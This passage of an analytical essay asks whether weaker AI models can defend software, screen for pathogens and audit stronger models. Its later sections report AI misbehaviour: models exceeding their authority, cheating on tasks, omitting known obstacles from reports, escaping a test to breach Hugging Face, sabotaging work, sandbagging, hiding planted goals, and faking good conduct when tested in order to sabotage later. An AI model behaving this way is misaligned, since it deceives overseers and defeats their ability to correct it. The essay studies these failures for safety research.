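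OpenAI did sell a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares that model with its successor. As premise 3 would lead you to expect, OpenAI held back its strongest model and offered customers a weaker one. But this is one decision by one company, and a company can hold back its flagship because a fault would do more harm there, even if the smaller model has a milder version of the same fault.

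Other comparisons favor the more capable model. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that OpenAI recreated the Hugging Face incident and tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in it without the usual safeguards. Sol exceeded its authority 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior.

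*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the independent findings that made Astra look worse. OpenAI's results and the independent findings could still both be correct, because OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about, and a developer can fix one kind of misbehavior without fixing another. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide for testing, but it warned that a full assessment requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown.

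Good scores can also mislead if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises this doubt about Astra. In the test that the post analyzes, the older GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reasoned about the test itself, so the problem isn't confined to Astra. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so even a real improvement in Astra's behavior would not necessarily make it easier to trust.

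AISI's cheating rates do not rise steadily with capability either. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In cybersecurity tests, the cheating rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for Anthropic's models were lower, at 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

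GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two companies' models is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that a developer's training methods matter as well as capability. The gap does not show that Anthropic's models are reliably safe. In a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks, AISI discovered that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

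The best comparison would be between a stronger and a weaker model that one company trained at about the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol come close. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely than it was to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. A model that doesn't report that it couldn't test a patch could badly hurt a hospital, and choosing the cheaper model would not have avoided this problem.

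A cheaper model also isn't necessarily weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on its evaluation of everyday tasks, at about one-seventh of the cost, and came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming benchmark. The two 6.2 models still differ in some ways, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol did not. But a developer that treats its cheaper models as the trusted ones could soon be trusting systems about as capable, at many tasks, as the flagship that had worried AISI.

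These comparisons support premise 3 mainly by showing that weaker models can do less harm. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules in OpenAI's test, but it could not take over Zero Energy. There is much less evidence that weaker models are better behaved. That is a problem for jobs such as finding new software flaws. A model skilled enough to find them for a defender could usually help an attacker too, so its owner can no longer count on it being too weak to do much damage.

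Studying a model can help even when the findings are bad. A hospital that knows GPT-5.6 Sol tends to exceed its authority can have it write patches on an isolated copy of the network and have an engineer install them. The hospital would find it harder to choose the right precautions for a model released last month.

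## Defending software and other systems

Premise 1, that non-alignment uses require less skill than automated alignment research, is easiest to test in software defense. Several groups have tried models of different strengths on the same flaws, and public records show how many flaws people later fixed.

Finding and fixing a flaw takes at least five steps. Someone has to search the program, which may contain hundreds of thousands of files, for code worth examining, and then recognize the flaw in that code. Someone then has to discard the false alarms, write a patch, and install it on the machines that run the program. A model could be good enough for one of these steps but far too weak for the next.

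Much of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from the public because it thought nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, and also used the model to search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The flaws Anthropic described included a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in a related system, OpenBSD.

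### Recognizing a flaw

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, tested whether much cheaper models could recognize these two. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports the results. (Stanislav Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist.)

In the FreeBSD test, AISLE gave eight models the single function that contained the flaw, briefly explained how it fits into the system, and asked for a security assessment. Each model answered once, without any tools. All eight found the flaw, a missing length check much like the one in the hospital's booking system. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, has only 3.6 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each fragment of text) and cost 11 cents per million fragments.

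The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because it depends on what a comparison does when a counter grows so large that it wraps around. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained it fully in one answer and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. The other models did worse, and Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

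After AISLE published these results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. AISLE then ran most of the models on both versions, usually three times each. The models found the flaw in the original every time, but most also reported it in the patched version.

| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that called the repaired FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|
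| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

The score of eight out of eight on FreeBSD is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that calls every function dangerous would also find every flaw. It is still some evidence, since the models also worked out roughly how much room the function had left in memory. GPT-OSS-120b did well on both versions, but a model that is right only 80 percent of the time would get three out of three about half the time.

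GPT-OSS-120b failed a third test, in which AISLE showed more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is safe. Several small open models correctly identified it as safe, while many larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not. AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it. The results suggest that a model's overall capability is a poor predictor of its performance on a particular security task, though a test on one piece of code can't show that smaller models are generally better at this.

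Fort acknowledges the main objection to these tests, that AISLE had already found the relevant code for the models. The prompts also often contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about wraparound. He therefore treats the results as an upper bound on what the same models would achieve if they had to search a whole program alone. He replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search before using the model.

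### Searching a whole program

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested how much the narrowing matters. It compared three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two that Semgrep classes as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model looked for each flaw eight times in the whole file and eight times in the single function.

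When given the whole file, the models nearly always failed. Only one of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD flaw, by Qwen, named the right function as the main problem. Two of the 40 attempts on the FreeBSD flaw did so, both by GPT-5.4. Semgrep concludes that none of the models could find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints".

Semgrep's own tables for the single function are more favorable than that. On FreeBSD, the three flagship models identified the flaw in all 24 attempts, though Gemini's answers lacked some of the detail, and Qwen identified it in seven of eight. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave at least two of the three parts of the explanation every time. Gemini missed the flaw every time. In at least one attempt, DeepSeek described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

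The difficult step for these models was therefore finding the right function in the file. Semgrep got consistently better results when a conventional program first selected suspicious places for the model to examine. Both companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they sell systems built around models. But Semgrep agreed with AISLE on this point in the same post where it criticized AISLE's method.

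Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two of its eight whole-file attempts. If its true success rate is one in four, it has about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.75^8) of finding the flaw at least once in eight tries. A defender can afford many more tries with a cheap model. However, each try also produces false alarms, and repetition doesn't help when a model's chance of success is close to zero, as it may have been for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD file.

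Neither company tested Mythos, so we can't tell from their results how large its advantage was. According to Fort, Anthropic also used Mythos as part of a larger system, which ranked files by how promising they looked, ran many copies of the model on different files, and filtered the results.

### Flaws in real programs

Fort's better evidence is AISLE's record outside these tests. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts 23 previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. AISLE discovered 20 of them. In the April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also found three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there.

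A Mythos scan of curl, a program that devices use to transfer data, reported five flaws as confirmed. Curl's maintainers (the people who look after the open-source project) accepted only one, and considered it minor.

The objection about isolated code does not apply to this record, because AISLE searched entire programs and the maintainers confirmed what it found. The record is good evidence that defenders can find serious flaws without Mythos, but weaker evidence about how capable a model they need. AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and Fort does not say which ones found which flaws. The company has also been searching real programs since mid-2025, so it may simply have spent more time on some of them.

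Two of Anthropic's models have been used to find security flaws in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos. The two searches may have differed in time and computing power, but a twelvefold difference probably reflects a real gain in ability. The earlier result matters more for premise 1, because it shows that Opus 4.6 was already well above the threshold for useful work, even though it left hundreds of flaws for a stronger model to find.

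### Discarding false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that flags all ten but also flags 10 percent of the sound functions will produce 1,009 reports, of which 999 are false. If it flags only 1 percent of the sound functions, it will still produce about 100 false reports. A model with a false-alarm rate that seems low in a small test can therefore overwhelm the people who have to read its reports.

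A defender can filter the reports by trying to trigger each flaw in a running copy of the program. Semgrep points out that a working attack proves the flaw is real, although discarding every report without one also discards some real flaws. Fort thinks defenders seldom need complete attacks, since they can repair a flaw without knowing how an intruder would use it. A crash is often convincing enough. But if only a full attack would be convincing, the defender needs a much more capable model.

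AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which engineers used several recent models to look for mistakes in a separate copy of the institute's research platform. Asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of these problems were less serious than reported or could not be used by an attacker at all. Only experienced engineers who knew the system could filter the reports, so this method ended up taking the most human time.

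Still, every model AISI used found something worth fixing, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model fees. A fairly weak model can help with this work if an expert can check its output. A hospital without such an expert needs a much more capable model.

### Getting patches written and installed

As of November 2, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its disclosures. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported.

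The number of reported flaws without a known patch has roughly tripled since May 22, from 1,499 to 4,458. On that date, the same dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws (Openwall, 2026). Since then, maintainers have patched another 532 flaws, while Anthropic has reported another 3,491.

Some of the recent reports are too new to judge, since the software industry customarily gives maintainers 90 days. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a group of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check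 his counts against the public record.

A more capable model would not remove most of this backlog. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. In May, it reported that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch serious flaws, and that some had asked it to slow its reporting.

Companies fixing their own code patched flaws much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, an openly sold model that is less skilled than Mythos at finding subtle flaws, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. The companies' flaws may have been easier or less serious, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that the companies could change their own code, while open-source projects usually depend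 on volunteers.

A patch also does nothing until someone installs it. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if few users have updated. A hospital may leave an old scanner unpatched for years because the manufacturer has not approved the new software.

### Attacks with many steps

The strongest models have a clearer advantage at long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

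Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was less capable. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so for about 20 flaws on average.

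These tests measure skill at attacking. Defenders can install patches without that skill, but it helps them find out which mistakes are dangerous in combination. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, an ordinary user could have reached other people's data through a chain of five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain. The most capable models could link several faults in this way, so a defender with a weaker model might know about each fault without realizing that the combination was urgent.

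Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. A hospital could use such a model without sending patient data to another company, and nobody could take the model away. Criminals could also use one and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated networks, where AISI had less evidence.

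AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a defender who relies on open-weight models is about one to one and a half doublings behind the frontier. The lag could grow again, because AISI made the estimate before any open-weight model had made a jump like those of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

AISI's simulated networks, including The Last Ones, had no human defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion about Mythos to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

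### When the attacker has the stronger model

Many people would accept that weaker models can find ordinary flaws but doubt that they can protect anyone from a more capable AI. How capable the defender's model must be for that job depends on how capable the attacker's model is. If attackers have a model that finds flaws the defender's model can't, a clean report from the defender's model gives little assurance that the system is secure.

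An attacker also needs fewer successes than a defender. Suppose a defender using a weaker model leaves ten flaws in a program, any of which would let an intruder in, and the attacker's model has a 20 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the defender had removed nine of the ten flaws, the attacker would still have a 20 percent chance of getting in.

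Fort replies that attackers often have to combine several flaws, so defenders can stop an attack they never thought of by repairing some of the flaws it needs. The effect could be large. Suppose an intruder must get through three layers of protection, each with ten flaws like those above. The chance of finding a way through all three is about 71 percent. If the defender leaves only one flaw in each layer, the chance falls to 0.8 percent.

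This calculation treats the attacker's chances at each layer as independent, which favors the defender. A model that can find the subtle flaw in the first layer will probably do well at the others too. And some flaws are enough by themselves, such as the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that gave an outsider complete control of affected machines.

Defenders could get early access to the strongest model, before attackers have anything similar, as the Glasswing partners did. That would keep them from falling behind, but they would have to use a frontier model instead of a weaker one and accept all the problems of trusting it. The access may also be narrow or temporary. Fort reports that a US government directive later suspended access to Mythos for people who were not US nationals.

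Early access also helps only if defenders can make repairs before it ends. By November, seven months after Mythos appeared, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. If the attacker is a rogue AI, defenders may get no early access. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had broken out of a test, and the next escape could involve a model that nobody outside its developer has used.

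Some defenses, such as formal verification, keep working however capable the attacker is. In formal verification, someone writes an exact description of what a program must and must not do, then proves mathematically that the code always meets it. For the booking system, the description might require that no file name can overflow the memory set aside for it. If the proof is correct, no such file name exists for even a superintelligence to find.

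A small, simple program can check each step of such a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a trusted model or a scheming model wrote it. This makes verification unusually suitable for models that developers don't fully trust. But finding the proof may take a very capable model, and the proof covers only what the description mentions. An intruder could still steal a password or exploit a fault in the hardware. People also have to write the description correctly, which is hard for a large program whose owners have never agreed on exactly what it should do.

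**Removing whole classes of flaw.** An approach that takes less work is to use a programming language that makes certain mistakes impossible. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. A common mistake is to keep using memory after releasing it, which can crash the program or let an attacker in. In the safe part of the language Rust, code with this mistake won't build.

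According to a count in *TWiR quote of the week*, a thread on a Rust forum, 108 of the last 150 changes to Bun had to do with memory safety, and 75 dealt with mistakes that a language with Rust's protections would have rejected.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which was near the frontier at the time. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is not an independent test.)

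Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model. Then dozens of copies translated the files in parallel. For each piece of work, two other copies reviewed the new code, seeing nothing else, and looked for reasons it might fail. One of them caught code that built without errors but would have released the same memory twice. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run it on the new version. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the process when something went wrong.

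The translation did not remove every memory flaw. The new version still contains sections of "unsafe" Rust, where programmers can turn off some of the protections, and Bun relies on several libraries written in C and C++. Many older programs lack tests as thorough as Bun's, which would make it much harder to tell whether a translation had broken something.

Rewriting software like this may need a model close to the frontier. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages to new languages within a month using both Fable 5 and the weaker Opus 4.8, but it doesn't say how much each model contributed. But once a program is in safe Rust, the protection comes from the language, so the owner doesn't need a better model each time attackers get one.

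Older precautions also have this advantage. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and two-factor authentication, partly because they help even when a patch arrives late. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, offers some evidence that hardening still works against the best models. Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The next model may succeed, and most organizations are nowhere near fully hardened.

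Monitoring can catch some of the intruders that get in anyway. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alarm system detected nothing the AI agent did, while a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. A newer model can apparently be better at breaking in without being much better at hiding, so a defender's monitoring could stay useful for longer than its methods of finding flaws.

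### Watching for pathogens

Outside computing, physical equipment can limit a defense more than AI does. Suppose a city checks its sewage for dangerous pathogens. Workers collect samples once a week, delivery takes a day, the laboratory takes three days to read the genetic material, and a model compares the results with known pathogens in an hour. A pathogen that arrives just after a collection would go unnoticed for about 11 days. A faster model could save at most an hour, while daily collection would save six days.

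A better model might still detect a new pathogen that an older one would miss. But the city couldn't benefit from it without the samples and the laboratory, and an early warning would do little good if no official had the authority to act on it.

Screening DNA orders depends even more on institutions. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and much of this matching doesn't require advanced AI. If someone used AI to design a harmful sequence unlike anything on the list, the screening software would have to improve, so the threshold is partly relative here too. But a customer refused by one company can go to another that doesn't screen. Closing that gap would require a rule that covers every supplier and someone to enforce it.

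## Evaluating other AI systems

Delays in adopting AI matter less in evaluation than in hospitals or DNA screening, because the companies that build AI do much of the testing themselves and have used AI to help with it since 2025. The main difficulty is that the system being tested may be more capable than the one testing it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would switch off human oversight while helping doctors. Evaluators have to write a scenario in which the model might do this, run it many times with small variations, and grade the transcripts. They then have to find out what caused any odd behavior, weigh all the evidence, and judge how risky the model is.

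### Running and grading the tests

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a free tool that automates most of the middle steps. A researcher first describes a scenario in a few sentences. In one of Anthropic's examples, the tested model reviews a complex patient case and finds a memo. According to the memo, administrators monitor its advice and will shut down systems that prefer expensive treatments. The model also has access to a settings file that can disable the monitoring. An AI auditor plays the hospital administrator, invents the patient files, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. An AI judge then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the model deceived the user.

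Using Petri saves a lot of work. Anthropic rebuilt one experiment with it in about 15 minutes, while the original had taken more than an afternoon.

For Petri's launch, Anthropic tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 111 scenarios. The five models it used as auditors and judges included the older Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. So models somewhat behind the frontier were already running and grading tests of stronger ones in 2025. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model, and AISI relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

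People still had to come up with the scenarios. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, though good at producing variations on a human's idea. METR reported progress in evaluation design in November, so this step may not need people for much longer.

AI judges agree fairly well with human scores. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one behavior. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges, using a correlation that equals 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. For comparison, when Anthropic had a Petri judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

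Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on transcripts that showed the behavior either clearly or hardly at all. However, 40 transcripts is a small sample, and Gupta and colleagues had refined their instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably inflated both models' results. The researchers found o4-mini and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b less suitable as judges.

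Judges can also be biased. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic reduced this bias by averaging ratings over all 25 pairings of auditor and judge.

A judge probably needs only a fixed level of capability to grade plain misbehavior. If a model deletes a file and then denies it, the judge only has to follow the transcript, however capable that model is. But if a model weakens a program with one subtle change, the judge has to understand the program well enough to notice.

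### Looking for planted flaws

Nobody knows how many problems a normal model has, so nobody can tell what fraction of them an audit found. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and check whether an auditor finds it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports tests of three AI agents. One agent had to build a test for a behavior from a description of it. In 88 percent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

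The third agent had the hardest job, discovering the hidden goal of a model that its developers had trained to keep the goal secret. It succeeded in only 13 percent of runs, often because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams had found the goal in the same exercise.

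AuditBench is a much larger test of the third kind of job. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behavior in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or fictional documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

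The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses per investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest group and 22.2 percent of investigations of the hardest.

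Haiku may have failed to find some planted behaviors because the models seldom showed them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base, Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all of their Llama models showed the planted behavior more than the original model did, but the difference may have been small for some.

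A more serious problem for premise 1 is that Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and probably more capable. The results show that a small, cheap model can do a useful share of this work, but not how well it would do against a more capable target. Petri's launch tests paired weaker auditors with stronger targets, but those targets had no planted flaws, so nobody knows how much the auditors missed.

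### Adding up the evidence

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its normal audit could catch a model trying to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared for the test. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they did.

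Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. On its own, the automated system identified only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then reviewed the same material for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

The AI's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report on two of the saboteurs left those transcripts out. All five models behaved erratically, so a few transcripts showing sabotage hardly changed the averages. The researcher succeeded mainly by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

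Fixing this failure might not require a much more capable model. A rule that sends the 20 worst transcripts to a second judge might have caught all three saboteurs. But a model that hides its sabotage would leave fewer damning transcripts, so it would be harder to catch than these three were.

### When the tested model is more capable

The main objection to using weaker evaluators is that the capability an evaluator needs rises with the capability of the model it tests, because more capable models are better at noticing tests, finding loopholes in them and hiding what they are doing.

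Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the new model realizes that the hospital isn't real, it may leave the monitoring on, and the company learns little about what the model would do in a real hospital. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

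An auditor who sees only an AI model's responses can be misled, as one of Anthropic's saboteur models shows. In a simulated exchange, an employee ordered it, without authority, to release another AI model outside the company. In its private reasoning, the saboteur considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom to sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have given it the highest score.

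AI auditors reveal in many small ways that they are running a test. Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and some of its messages carried dates from before the tested model's training ended. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a second AI checks each of the auditor's moves and asks for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Together with better-written scenarios, this cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, but Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model said it was being tested. The added realism also led some models to overlook the opportunity to misbehave, because the auditor had placed it among routine files.

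A dangerous trend can look stable if audits get worse at catching misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 tasks and the audit catches half of these cases. Its successor misbehaves in 500, but hides it so well that the audit catches only a tenth. Both audits find 50 failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) works this out in a toy mathematical model, in which audited alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls toward zero. That result depends on the assumption that audits get worse as models grow. If detection improves instead, the gap between audited and true alignment can close.

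METR ran into a different problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
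|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its staff instead looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend. They concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time and could not fully automate AI research.

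A more capable judge might not have helped much here. METR had caught the cheating it was scoring, but it still had to work out what a model that cheats on a task could have done honestly. That required judging evidence from outside the test, which people did.

METR also found the visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator that only adds up bad behavior would rate that model as safer.

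### Advantages a weaker evaluator has

A weaker evaluator can still question a model in ways that no interrogator can question a person. It can erase the model's memory of a failed question and ask again, write the first words of the model's answer, inspect its internal calculations, and repeat all this thousands of times.

These methods can work without a very capable model. One behavior in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Haiku rarely discovered this in conversation, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. But one tool made the target write the user's messages, and some of the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, Haiku found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

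Access to a model's internals has helped less consistently. On one group of easier targets, five tools that use this access raised Haiku's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points, partly because an agent that receives a lot of noisy data can waste time on false leads. Developers can also retrain a small part of a suspect model to bring out what it hides. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* reports that this worked on all seven models that clearly had a behavior to find.

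Repeated attempts help here, as they do in searching for software flaws, but only if the attempts fail for different reasons. If the model being evaluated can distinguish every simulated hospital from a real one, running 10,000 simulations is no better than running ten.

Developers can make tests more realistic without a smarter auditor. An add-on to Petri runs tests with the same instructions and software that the model being tested has in real use, so the added realism doesn't depend on how well the auditor writes.

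A stored copy of a model doesn't change, so an evaluator could also study it for as long as it likes, but companies want to release models within weeks, and a six-month audit may end after a successor has replaced the model. Outside evaluators have less access, too. METR thinks that to check whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

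### Whether auditing is alignment research

Many researchers would count much of this work as alignment research. Anthropic publishes Petri, Bloom and AuditBench on the blog of its Alignment Science team, which says its work includes understanding and evaluating risks.

Premise 1 looks stronger if auditing a model for hidden aims counts as evaluation, because weaker models already do a good deal of this auditing. If it counts as alignment research instead, then weaker models already do a good deal of alignment research, and the difference between the two families shrinks. It is therefore safer to compare individual tasks. Grading a transcript for an obvious lie takes much less ability than discovering a secret goal. An alignment MVP would have to do both, along with the rest of the field's work, so some of this help should still be available well before an MVP is.

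Evaluating what a model can do is hard to separate from alignment research, which examines what a model is inclined to do, including whether it has hidden aims. For example, a model could sandbag a test of whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, failing on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only converse with models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the developer has some reason to think the model was trying.

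The two kinds of testing will probably become harder to separate. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because it thinks limited ability is still the more important reason current models are unlikely to escape human control catastrophically. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve, and developers will then have to rely much more on audits of their models' aims.

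## Helping rivals reach and keep agreements

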